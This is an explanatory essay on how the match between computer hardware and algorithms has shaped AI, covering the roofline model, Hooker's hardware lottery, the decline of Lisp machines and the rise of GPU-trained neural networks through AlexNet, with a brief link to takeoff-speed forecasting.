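# How the fit between hardware and algorithms has shaped AI, and what it implies for the speed of takeoff

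## What does it mean for an algorithm to fit a machine?

Hardware fit is the share of a machine's peak speed that a given algorithm can use. A machine can do only so many calculations a second and fetch only so many numbers from its memory in that time, and algorithms need these two capacities in very different proportions. Some keep a chip's arithmetic units busy almost continuously, while others leave them idle more than 99% of the time, waiting for data. Fit varies enough to change which methods are practical for a laboratory to try.

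Computer scientists disagree about how much the success of different approaches to AI depended on the hardware of the day rather than the merit of the ideas. Hardware fit also matters for forecasting the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If researchers found an algorithm that got much more out of the chips already in data centres, AI could improve sharply before anyone built new ones. Forecasters use the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which the chips to run many powerful AI systems already exist when someone finds the software.

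### Processors, memory and the path between them

A computer keeps its program and data in memory and calculates in a processor. In the design that the mathematician John von Neumann described in 1945, which most ordinary computers still broadly follow, instructions and data reach the processor through a shared channel. If they arrive more slowly than the processor can use them, it has to wait. Engineers call this limit the von Neumann bottleneck, and they call the channel's capacity memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Designers reduce the waiting with caches, small fast memories beside the arithmetic units that hold recently used numbers, but a cache helps only if the program needs those numbers again.

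Programs also differ in how much of their work can happen at once. Adding two lists of a million numbers is parallel work, since no addition depends on another. Simulating the weather hour by hour is sequential in time, because each hour starts from the result of the last. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in a laptop, has a few sophisticated cores that run long chains of varied instructions quickly. A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to many numbers together. The sequential part of a program limits how much such a chip can speed it up. By Amdahl's law, if a share s of the work is sequential, N processors speed up the whole program by a factor of at most 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N). If s is 5%, the program can never run more than 20 times faster, however many processors are added.

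Neural networks suit parallel machines unusually well. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight (a number adjusted in training) and adds up the products. If a layer's weights are arranged in a grid, with one row per unit, the layer's work is multiplying a matrix by a vector. When many inputs are processed together, it is multiplying one matrix by another. Operations on single numbers come in between, but they take little compute. *All About Rooflines*, part of How To Scale Your Model, a 2025 tutorial by Google DeepMind engineers, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". No entry in the matrix that results from a multiplication depends on any other, so thousands of arithmetic units can work on the entries side by side. Chips built or adapted for this arithmetic, such as GPUs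 and Google's TPU, are called accelerators.

### The roofline rule

A simple formula predicts how fast a program can run on a given chip. It needs a unit of work, the floating-point operation or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do on fractional numbers. FLOP/s is the number done per second. It also needs the program's arithmetic intensity: the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, put these together for the multicore CPUs of the time:

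attainable speed = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The second term is the number of operations per second that memory can supply with data. A chip that loads 10 bytes a second for a program doing 3 operations per byte cannot exceed 30 operations a second, whatever its peak. On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat, like the outline of a roof. A program under the sloped part is memory-bound, so extra arithmetic units would not speed it up, while a program under the flat part is compute-bound. The two parts meet at the break-even intensity, which is peak speed divided by bandwidth.

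NVIDIA's H100, for example, is a widely used GPU from 2022 with a listed memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and a listed peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers (a teraFLOP is a trillion operations). The chip reaches that peak only on matrices with a regular pattern of zeros. Its peak on ordinary matrices is half that, about 989 teraFLOP/s. Dividing 989 by 3.35 gives a break-even of about 295 FLOP per byte.

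A layer whose weights form a square matrix of 8,192 rows and columns has 67 million weights, which fill 134 megabytes at 2 bytes each. Multiplying the matrix by one vector takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 134 million FLOP, so the intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte. The H100 needs 40 microseconds to load the weights but only 0.14 microseconds to do the arithmetic, so it runs at 3.35 teraFLOP/s, a third of one percent of its peak.

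With a batch of b vectors, the chip loads the weights once and uses them b times, so the intensity rises to about b. The table shows the roofline limits for the H100 and for NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, which is now in full production. For Rubin, NVIDIA gives 4,000 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which puts the break-even intensity near 208.

| Vectors in the batch | H100, teraFLOP/s | H100, share of peak | Rubin, teraFLOP/s | Rubin, share of peak |
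|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 0.3% | 19.2 | 0.5% |
| 32 | 107 | 11% | 614 | 15% |
| 128 | 429 | 43% | 2,458 | 61% |
| 256 | 858 | 87% | 4,000 | 100% |
| 512 | 989 | 100% | 4,000 | 100% |

Moving the vectors also uses some bandwidth. For an n-by-n matrix, the exact intensity is bn / (n + 2b), so with n at 8,192 the H100 needs a batch of about 318. A chatbot writing for a single user, one word at a time, is near the top row. Training is at the bottom because it processes thousands of words together.

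Rubin's lower break-even means that, at 16 bits, it needs a slightly smaller batch than earlier chips to reach full speed. But its designers put most of its arithmetic into 4-bit numbers, where it reaches 35,000 teraFLOP/s. Each number then takes half a byte, so a batch of b gives about 4b FLOP per byte, and the chip needs a batch of roughly 456 to reach full speed.

Batching does not help every algorithm. If each input needs its own matrix, the chip cannot reuse a matrix across inputs. *How To Scale Your Model* works through that case at one byte per number and gets an intensity of about 2 FLOP per byte, whatever the batch size. Small matrices also do badly. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but moves only about 3n² numbers, so as the matrices shrink, arithmetic time falls faster than memory time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*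 applies this point to very large training runs spread over many chips. The links between chips have even less bandwidth than memory. In one example from *How To Scale Your Model*, a TPU must do 240 FLOP per byte moved from its own memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, and about 4,400 per byte moved over its link to a neighbour.

The formula gives an upper limit, and untuned code can fall far below it. Williams and his co-authors give figures for a machine with two dual-core AMD Opteron CPUs and a combined peak of 17.6 billion FLOP/s. A program that didn't balance its additions and multiplications could reach at most 8.8 billion. If it also didn't use the chips' instructions for handling several numbers at once, the limit dropped to 2.2 billion, an eighth of the peak. To close such gaps on accelerators, specialists write kernels, which are small, heavily tuned programs that each carry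 out one operation. Even then, an H100 usually reaches only 80–85% of its claimed peak. Utilisation, the share of the peak that a program reaches, depends on the kernel writers as well as on the algorithm.

The same paper gives a small example of a new chip speeding up some algorithms but not others. The Opteron's four-core successor had slightly more than four times the peak speed but the same peak memory bandwidth, which moved the break-even from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. A program at 4.4 could run four times faster on the new chip, while one at 1.0 gained almost nothing. If this happens over several generations, two methods that once ran about equally fast end up running at very different speeds, though neither has changed.

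### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She says that an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. Suppose one method runs at 40% utilisation and another at 1%. The second must reach the same result with a fortieth of the operations to finish at the same time. If it needs a tenth of the operations, it still takes four times as long, and most researchers would drop it even though it needs far fewer operations.

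Hooker's argument rests on what she calls the Anna Karenina principle, that a breakthrough needs many things to go right and fails if any one of them is missing. Suitable hardware is one of those things, so a good idea can fail for lack of it, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the idea was bad. Her main example is neural networks, which went a long time without suitable chips.

Her explanation, that training networks on CPUs quickly exhausted memory bandwidth (the von Neumann bottleneck), needs some correction. It holds for a network that takes one example at a time, which does around 1 FLOP per byte or less, but much less well for batches. The older Opteron's arithmetic and memory bandwidth were balanced at about 1 FLOP per byte, which a batch of about four would reach even at 8 bytes per number. Such a CPU was therefore limited mostly by the speed of its arithmetic.

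Building a chip for a neglected idea takes a lot of money and time. Hooker put the cost of a next-generation chip at $30–80 million and the time at two to three years. That cost now looks far too low for a leading-edge design. International Business Strategies, a consultancy, estimates $725 million for a large chip on the 2-nanometre manufacturing process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Software accounts for about $314 million of that, several times Hooker's whole budget, and checking the design for another $154 million. The estimate assumes a company with no earlier designs to reuse, and TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* notes that many firms, especially start-ups, find cheaper ways. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the estimated design cost of OpenAI's first chip at $500 million. Sending a finished design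 to the factory alone costs tens of millions of dollars and normally takes about six months, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*, and the company may have to repeat this step if the chip does not work.

Development time seems to be falling. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, reports that the chip the two companies showed in June 2026 took nine months to develop. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI used AI in the design work and halved the usual schedule. The nine months may not cover all the work, since Reuters reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was close to finalising a first chip design. A faster schedule also helps an untested idea only if someone will pay for the chip, and Jalapeño was built to run models that already have an enormous market.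 Hooker points out that a chip makes commercial sense only if its use lasts more than three years, which pushes designers towards methods that have already succeeded.

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, both of Google DeepMind, describe the result on the blog Computer Architecture Today as a feedback loop in which chips suit certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies then build even more specialised chips. Researchers learn to recast their problems as chains of matrix multiplications so that they can benefit from decades of compiler work and chip design. Hooker's example of an idea that this loop disadvantages is capsule networks, a computer-vision design that runs reasonably well on CPUs but poorly on accelerators.

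Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also set out the opposing view, though they do not settle on it. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, holds that the methods which improve most as computing power grows will win in the end. Deep learning improved enormously when researchers gave it bigger machines, so on this view it won "fair and square", with little help from luck. The disagreement is partly over the word "better". Hardware can plainly favour a worse idea if "better" means needing fewer operations, which is the meaning Hooker's thesis depends on. But if it means getting more done per dollar on machines people can buy, then hardware fit is part of an idea's merit, and the lottery nearly disappears by definition. Sutton's argument also leaves open how the losing methods would have improved with as much of another kind of computing power, which nobody knows because most of the growth has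 been in one kind.

Hooker concedes the difficulty. There are few data points, she writes, and it is "hard to model the counterfactual" of an idea's fate on different hardware. History can still narrow the possibilities. For any idea whose fate someone credits to hardware, four questions are worth asking:

- Did the idea exist, in workable form, before suitable hardware did?
- Did it fail for lack of that hardware?
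- Did it succeed once the hardware came?
- What else changed at that time?

The last question matters most, because the Anna Karenina principle weakens Hooker's argument here. If success needs many things at once, a new chip arriving just before a breakthrough does not show that only the chip was missing. Larger datasets, lower prices or a fix to the method itself may have arrived in the same few years. The question about later success cannot be answered for an idea whose hardware never came. For those ideas, the best available evidence is how much better a purpose-built chip performs than an ordinary one on the same task.

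Hooker's earliest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine, an 1837 design for a mechanical computer that could in principle carry out any calculation. Babbage never built it, "in part", Hooker says, because he had trouble making parts precise enough. Programmable machines succeeded a century later, once radio and radar had made vacuum tubes common. But Hooker describes their builders as rediscovering Babbage's principles rather than continuing his work, and much else had changed by then, including a war in which governments urgently wanted machines for breaking codes. This suggests that hardware held Babbage back but probably wasn't the only obstacle. No worse idea won in his place, so the engine is a better example of an idea that came before its hardware than of a lottery.

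## Why did Lisp machines lose to ordinary computers?

Lisp machines were single-user computers of the 1980s with processors designed around Lisp, then the usual programming language for AI research in the United States. Their makers fitted the hardware to the method instead of choosing methods to suit existing hardware, so the machines offer a rare measure of how much a good fit helps and how long the benefit lasts. Within about ten years, cheaper general-purpose workstations drove them out of the market.

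### Expert systems and the cost of Lisp

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI research was symbolic. Researchers wrote knowledge down as symbols and explicit rules, and their programs applied the rules to draw conclusions. An expert system did this for one narrow job. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts, turned their answers into if-then rules, ran the rules on test cases, and went back to the experts when the program made a mistake. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes the best-known success, XCON, which turned customers' orders for VAX computers into configurations that the factory could build. Its first version had 480 rules. The manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), estimated that XCON and a sister program saved it over $40 million a year.

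Lisp, short for "list processing", suits such programs because its lists can grow, shrink and contain other lists while the program runs. But this flexibility made Lisp slow on ordinary computers. In Fortran, the programmer declares in advance that x and y are integers, so the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) can turn x + y into a single add instruction. In Lisp, x may be an integer at one moment and a list at the next, so an ordinary computer had to look up the types of x and y, jump to the right kind of addition, add, and label the result with its type. Often a variable held only the address of a number, so the computer also had to fetch each number from memory and find space for the result.

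Memory was another limit. The PDP-10, a DEC computer that staff at many AI laboratories shared, used 18-bit addresses, so a program could reach only 262,144 words of memory, too few for a large expert system. *Symbolics, Inc*, a student study by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes how these limits led Thomas Knight and others at MIT's AI laboratory to start work on a computer for Lisp in 1974. In 1980 a group largely from the laboratory founded Symbolics to sell such machines. A rival, Lisp Machines Inc., came from the same laboratory, and Texas Instruments and Xerox also sold Lisp machines.

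### Checking types while adding

David Moon's *Symbolics Architecture* (January 1987) describes the Symbolics 3600 series. Each word of memory had 36 bits. An integer used 32 of them plus a 2-bit type tag, and an address used 28 plus a 6-bit type tag. To add two values, the processor treated them as integers while a separate circuit checked their tags. If both were integers, the processor kept the sum, and the whole operation took one clock cycle. Otherwise, it discarded the sum and switched to a slower routine for the right types. Because the check took no extra time in the common case, programmers had no reason to turn it off.

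The remaining two bits in each word let lists take up less memory. An ordinary Lisp list uses two words per element, one for the element itself and one for the address of the rest of the list. When the elements sit side by side in memory, a 2-bit code meaning "the next element follows directly" can replace that address. A list of two elements then takes two words instead of four.

Tags also helped with garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory that a program no longer needs. The collector has to find every address still in use, and the tags let it tell an address from a number with the same bits. Moon estimated that the extra bits required about 10% more memory.

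To measure the benefit, Moon compared machines with the same cycle time, about 200 nanoseconds. On Boyer, a small theorem-proving program that mostly manipulates lists, the Symbolics 3640 ran 1.75 to 3.9 times as fast as DEC's VAX-11/780, depending on which version of Lisp the VAX used. The VAX ran Boyer with error checks off and the Symbolics ran it with them on, so the Symbolics had a larger advantage for anyone who wanted the checks. On a Fortran test, the VAX was 1.8 times as fast as the Symbolics.

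Moon worked for Symbolics and warned against taking the numbers very seriously, but they are consistent with the timings Richard Gabriel published in *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems* in 1985. Gabriel's table also shows an IBM 3081 mainframe finishing the Boyer benchmark in 2.3 seconds, against 12.0 for the Symbolics 3600. Anyone with access to a mainframe could already run Lisp faster than on a Lisp machine. Symbolics offered good speed to one person at a desk, with full error checking and excellent debugging tools.

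### NASA's timings

By 1988 there were about 7,000 Lisp machines, according to an industry analyst quoted by Graylin and colleagues. A Symbolics 3600-series machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000 that year. Sun Microsystems workstations started at $14,000 and could run Lisp well enough for development, along with much other software. Symbolics' product revenue had fallen from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988.

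In *Analysis of a Benchmark Suite to Evaluate Mixed Numeric and Symbolic Processing* (1992), Ragharan and Galant timed a Symbolics 3675 and several ordinary computers for NASA. They wrote most of the programs in both Lisp and Ada, a language in which programmers declare types in advance. The table gives elapsed times in seconds for four of the tests. Boyer and Browse work mainly on lists, Linpack solves systems of linear equations, and AutoclassII is a real application that sorts the spectra of stars into classes.

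| Test | Symbolics 3675, Lisp | Sun-4, Lisp | MIPS M/2000, Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyer | 31.0 | 7.5 | 23.0 |
| Browse | 18.5 | 6.2 | 56.0 |
| Linpack | 138.1 | 398.5 | 29.0 |
| AutoclassII | 315.9 | 1,402.8 | 340.0 |

The Lisp machine did worse than the Sun on list processing, which it was designed for, but better on arithmetic. The Boyer benchmark handles only symbols and lists, so there are few types to check. The Linpack benchmark makes millions of references to arrays of fractional numbers, and for each one the Sun had to check types and follow addresses in software, so the Lisp machine's tags gave it an advantage there.

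But few people would have chosen Lisp to solve equations. The MIPS machine ran Linpack in Ada nearly five times as fast as the Symbolics ran it in Lisp. Even in Lisp, programmers could recover most of the lost speed on an ordinary computer. On a DEC 8800, Ragharan and Galant cut Linpack from 657 seconds to 157 by declaring the types, and to 81 by also giving Lisp more memory. The Symbolics 3675 took 138 seconds without declarations. So on numerical work, the special hardware mainly saved programmers effort.

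Ragharan and Galant warn that their timings are "not intended as criteria for measuring the relative merits of the hardware systems". They meant to study the test programs, and they ran every machine on its default settings. The Boyer result in particular may be unfair to Symbolics. Gabriel had recorded 9.4 seconds of processor time, plus 1.8 for garbage collection, on a 3600 with a unit that fetched instructions in advance. The 3675 had similar hardware but took 25.5 seconds of processor time in NASA's test. Differences in memory or in the version of Lisp might explain the gap. With Gabriel's figure, the Sun-4 is about one and a half times as fast as the Lisp machine instead of four times. The Sun-4 was also the newer design. Sun launched it in 1987, when Symbolics was already selling the 3675.

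### How long a specialised chip stays ahead

Suppose a specialised chip starts out *a* times as fast as the general chips of its day, and that general chips double in speed every T years. If the specialised chip does not improve, the general chips draw level after t years, when 2^(t/T) = a. So the lead lasts

t = T × log₂(a)

With a = 4 and T = 1.5, that is three years. Doubling the starting lead to 8 adds only another eighteen months.

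A maker of specialised chips can also release new ones. If its chips double in speed every S years, with S longer than T, its lead lasts log₂(a) / (1/T − 1/S) years. With S = 2 and the other numbers unchanged, the lead lasts twelve years. The closer the maker comes to keeping pace, the longer its lead lasts.

Moon expected ordinary machines always to be "a couple of years ahead" in cycle time and in price per cycle, because their larger market could pay for more development. If speed doubles every eighteen months, a two-year lead makes a machine about 2.5 times as fast. Dividing Moon's 1.75 to 3.9 by 2.5 leaves 0.7 to 1.55. On Moon's own figures, then, the Lisp machine had little or no net speed advantage over the VAX's successors, even if Symbolics delivered every new model on time. The eighteen-month doubling time is an assumption, but a doubling time of two years gives only 0.9 to 1.95.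 Graylin and colleagues report that the 3600 series in fact came about a year late and its successor about two years late. With speed doubling every eighteen months, each year of delay reduces a machine's relative speed by a further factor of 1.6.

Better compilers further reduced the Lisp machines' lead. Lucid, a company that sold Lisp for ordinary computers, copied the tag idea in software. Its smallest objects took eight bytes, so the last three bits of an address carried no information, and Lucid used them for the type. Ragharan and Galant explain that simple integer arithmetic then took only one or two ordinary instructions, as long as the numbers were already in registers. Gabriel, who collected timings for four years, saw some Lisp systems become two or three times as fast overall, about the same speedup that the special hardware had provided at equal cycle times.

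### Markets and management

Symbolics co-founder Dan Weinreb gives his account of why the company failed in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*. New compilers made Lisp on ordinary machines "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes". Meanwhile, Sun and its competitors could buy increasingly fast and cheap processors from firms such as Intel and Motorola, and programs written for the Unix operating system ran on all their workstations. Symbolics had to develop both its processor and its software alone. It had hoped other companies would sell applications for its machines, but only ICAD, which made design software, produced one that ran exclusively on them.

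Demand fell as well. Many of Symbolics' customers depended on grants from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which cut its AI funding in the late 1980s. A backlash against expert systems came at about the same time. Weinreb also blames quarrels among Symbolics' managers, long leases on buildings the company turned out not to need, and a culture in which anyone who doubted the special hardware "just didn't get it".

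Graylin and colleagues mostly blame Symbolics' management. In their account, the researchers ran the company, and nobody could agree on its main goal. Symbolics designed its own monitors, which Moon later called secondary to the main goal. Many customers in the late 1980s wanted its software without the expensive computer, but it did not switch fully to selling software until 1993. Investors made the company delay or cut back work on a single-chip processor, which Graylin and colleagues think would have let it compete in the market for cheaper workstations. The investors also made it drop a project to run Lisp programs on Intel's processors.

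An unusual processor alone does not explain why the cheapest Symbolics machine cost 2.6 times as much as the cheapest Sun. Moon wrote that the processor usually made up less than a quarter of a system's cost, and that power supplies and disk drives cost the same for Lisp machines as for ordinary computers. Low sales volumes, custom parts and high margins probably explain more of the price gap.

Weinreb calls the student study excellent but disputes several points. The study emphasises money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme known as Star Wars. He thinks DARPA's funding in general mattered, not that programme in particular. He also notes that the students do not ask why so much software existed for Sun's machines, or why Apollo, which sold conventional workstations, failed too.

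The larger problem with blaming management is that it doesn't explain why no other company made a lasting business out of Lisp machines. Lisp Machines Inc. had academic managers much like those of Symbolics, but Texas Instruments and Xerox were large, established companies. The students themselves write that Sun's cheap workstations forced every maker of Lisp machines out of the market. Bad management can explain why Symbolics fell so fast and why it failed to become a software company in time, but competition from cheaper computers that improved faster better explains why the other makers failed too.

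### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan separately launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year government plan to build parallel machines that could perform logical inference, according to Brewminate. The project's engineers favoured logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer searches for a chain of rules that proves an answer. Unlike a Lisp machine with one processor, a parallel machine can follow many possible chains at once.

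The plan alarmed other governments. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor most closely associated with expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless it spent heavily on the technology. Britain and the European Community set up their own programmes, and DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983.

The Japanese engineers built working prototypes, but by the late 1980s, Graylin and colleagues write, the project was clearly no closer to human-like AI than the Americans were. Its goals went well beyond hardware and included conversation in ordinary language, so the project could have disappointed even if its machines were good at inference. Still, the result suggests that faster inference was not the main thing AI lacked.

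### Did symbolic AI fail for want of hardware?

The hardware lottery is a poor explanation for the decline of expert systems, because they declined after suitable hardware had arrived. Symbolic AI got computers built for Lisp, its main language, in the early 1980s, and by the end of the decade ordinary workstations ran Lisp programs even faster, at a lower price. The influence seems to have run mostly from expert systems to hardware, since the makers of Lisp machines lost many of their customers when companies lost interest in expert systems.

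The Strategic Computing Initiative came close to a direct test. According to Communications of the ACM, its planners assumed that existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved, and they also funded better computers, including parallel machines such as the Connection Machine. Speech recognition went well, but most of the other projects disappointed. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving land vehicle project, and it later shifted its computing research towards numerical work. But the trial lasted only four years, and budget cuts also played a part.

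The stronger evidence is the cost of maintaining expert systems. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and software of its internal expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. Like expert systems, relational databases began as a bold idea of doubtful practicality and reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities, but they became standard business software. Oracle grew into one of the world's most successful companies by selling them for ordinary computers.

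Cyc, the most ambitious symbolic project of the period, had a similar difficulty. Doug Lenat set out in 1983 to write down everyday knowledge by hand, and estimated that an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years. The project received more than $500 million and collected some 30 million rules. It never reached the point where Lenat expected it to learn the rest by reading, partly because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build.

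One remaining defence of symbolic AI is that its programs never got the growth in parallel computing power that graphics processors later gave to matrix arithmetic. Gabriel observed that Lisp programs jump around in memory more than most, which makes them hard to speed up with caches. They suit graphics processors even less. With thousands of times more computing power of the right kind, symbolic programs could have searched through far more possibilities, and some abandoned methods might have worked. But faster computers would not have removed the need for people to write and correct the rules in the expert systems that companies gave up on.

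## Why did neural networks have to wait for graphics chips?

Researchers had worked out the main methods for neural networks more than twenty years before cheap parallel machines that suited them arrived. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network with several layers, became widely known in 1986. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a convolutional network, which checks every part of an image for the same small patterns, to read handwritten postcodes. Yet most AI researchers took such networks seriously only after 2012. Hooker calls this period "the lost decades" and attributes it "in large part" to incompatible hardware.

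By 1998 convolutional networks recognised handwritten digits better than any rival method, and banks used them to process cheques. But nobody had got them to work well on ordinary photographs, and interest faded. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, named two obstacles in his 1989 review *Connectionist Learning Procedures*. The methods worked on small tasks, but for realistic ones they had to learn faster and generalise better to examples outside the training set. Better hardware helps directly with learning speed but only indirectly with generalisation.

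### Why training suits a graphics chip

Training shows a network some examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Backpropagation works out the adjustments. Take a layer with a weight matrix W and a batch of inputs X, one column per example. Most of the work is three matrix multiplications:

- forward pass: Y = WX
- backward pass: G = WᵀE
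- weight update: ΔW = −ηEXᵀ

E holds the rate at which the error changes with each entry of Y, G holds the same for each entry of X, and η is the size of the step. Each multiplication takes about the same number of operations, so training on an example takes about three times as many operations as running the network on it. The layers have to be computed in order, and so do successive updates, but the work within each multiplication can be done in parallel.

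Drawing a video game is similar work. A graphics chip runs the same short program, called a shader, for every pixel on the screen, and it can process the pixels in any order.

### Parallel machines of the 1980s

Engineers in the 1980s measured training speed in connections per second, the number of links between units that a computer could process in both the forward and backward passes in one second. LeCun's network, which took three days to train on a Sun-4 workstation, trained at about 40,000 connections per second.

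Much faster machines already existed. Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues (1988), in *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed*, reached 17 million connections per second on Warp, a row of ten processors that cost about $350,000. Their first program divided the network among the processors, which then spent much of their time fetching weights from memory. Their second program gave nine of the processors ten training examples each and passed the weights down the row, so that each processor used a weight ten times before passing it on. The tenth processor added up the weight changes. Batching on a modern accelerator uses the same method. With this program, the group trained a network for steering a van, with 105,084 connections, in about three and a half hours. At Warp's speed, LeCun's three-day run would have taken about ten minutes, though the program handled only fully connected networks and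 would have needed rewriting.

Witbrock and Zagha (1989) went much further on the GF11, an experimental IBM computer. They reached 900 million connections per second with only 356 of its 566 processors working.

Hooker says little about these results. She lists the Connection Machine, a parallel computer from Thinking Machines, among several computers that favoured logic programming in Lisp and Prolog and suited neural networks poorly. She is only partly right. The Connection Machine's inventor, Danny Hillis, had symbolic AI in mind, and the first model had up to 65,536 one-bit processors with no circuits for fractional numbers. But Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg trained networks on it almost at once. In *Network learning on the connection machine* (1987), they report handling up to 16 million links at nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2 supercomputer. The bottleneck was communication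 between the processors, not the speed of the processors themselves.

Some of that difficulty came from the program. Blelloch and Rosenberg gave every weight its own processor, so most of the machine was idle when it ran NETtalk, a network of under 14,000 connections that learns to pronounce English text. Pomerleau and colleagues put its speed on NETtalk at 2.6 million connections per second, against 13 million for a larger network on the full machine. Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues, in *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, later stored a whole column of the network in each processor and passed values only between neighbours. Communication then took about a third of the time. With this layout and the new model's floating-point units, training ran at 40 million connections per second. All four authors worked at Thinking Machines and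 so had an interest in reporting high speeds, but the machine could clearly train networks.

Another machine on Hooker's list, the Ring Array Processor, doesn't belong there, because researchers in Berkeley built it specifically to train neural networks for speech recognition. It reached 106 million connections per second. The Symbolics 3600, which did suit Lisp, was far slower at this work. Zhang and colleagues list it at 35,000 connections per second, a seventh of the speed of a Sun 3.

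This hardware died out for much the same reasons as the Lisp machines. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard write in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005) that dedicated machines were expensive, unreliable, badly documented and "obsolete within a few years". Researchers could not share their programs with anyone who lacked the same machine. One of the three had taken part in or watched several such failures, including some with analogue chips. Hooker adds that there was no consumer market to pay for new versions, and that Thinking Machines went bankrupt after its DARPA money ran out.

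### Gaming cards, 2005 to 2009

Graphics cards avoided most of these problems because gamers paid for their development. A high-end card cost $200–500 in 2005, and each new generation ran the old code faster.

Steinkraus and colleagues considered several learning methods for GPUs and chose neural networks. They rejected most of the others, including decision trees and support vector machines (then the main rival to neural networks), because they needed too much memory access. A digit-recognition network with 1,000 hidden units trained 3.3 times as fast on an NVIDIA GeForce 6800 Ultra as it did with their ordinary code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But Intel's tuned mathematics library made training on the same Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the GPU was only about 1.5 times as fast as the Pentium running optimized code. An ATI card trained the network faster still, but it stored numbers with too little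 precision, and the network ended up with about twice the error rate.

Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) then sped up convolutional networks in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. They copied the overlapping patches of an image into the rows of a large matrix, which turned each convolution into one matrix multiplication. On character recognition, a graphics card made the networks 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast. The rearrangement alone made them 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on a CPU with a good matrix library, so again most of the gain came from better code.

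By 2009, NVIDIA had released CUDA, a system for writing general programs for its GPUs, so researchers no longer had to express their calculations as graphics operations. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used a GeForce GTX 280 to train deep belief networks, which learn features from unlabelled images one layer at a time. Training a network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks. Earlier published deep belief networks had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters.

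Their speed-up over a dual-core CPU ranged from 12.9 times for the smallest layer to 72.6 times for the largest. They attribute the difference to the GPU's efficiency on large matrices, but their timings suggest that the CPU's slowdown on larger layers also contributed. Per weight, the GPU ran 1.7 times faster on the largest layer than on the smallest, while the CPU ran 3.3 times slower. Measured against the CPU's best rate on any layer, the GPU's speed-up was about 19 times, still far above the 1.5 times of four years earlier.

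It also makes Hooker's description of the GPU as a "hardware fluke" less convincing. Gaming explains why the chips existed, but NVIDIA was deliberately making them useful for other work. Ian Buck, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, had already moved to the company when the paper appeared.

### AlexNet and the cat detector

Old methods became surprisingly good once they ran on these cards. In 2010 Dan Ciresan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, used ordinary backpropagation to train a plain network with five hidden layers and 12 million weights on a GTX 280. They trained it on a stream of artificially distorted digits. Their GPU code ran the forward and backward passes about 40 times as fast as a CPU, and training took about five days. The network got 0.35% of the test digits wrong, a record at the time.

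The next year the group moved to convolutional networks on GTX 480 and 580 cards, which ran them 10 to 60 times as fast as a CPU. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Ciresan, Meier and colleagues report the best published results on three benchmarks, with error rates of 0.35% on handwritten digits, 2.53% on photographs of toys and 19.51% on small colour pictures. AlexNet brought the jump in performance on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. Hooker credits that jump to this paper, but its three benchmarks did not include ImageNet.

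Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet in 2012 on two GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network had 60 million parameters, too many to train on one card, so they split it across both. Training took five to six days on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers gave no CPU timing, but they wrote that the network's size depended mainly on the cards' memory and on how long they were willing to wait.

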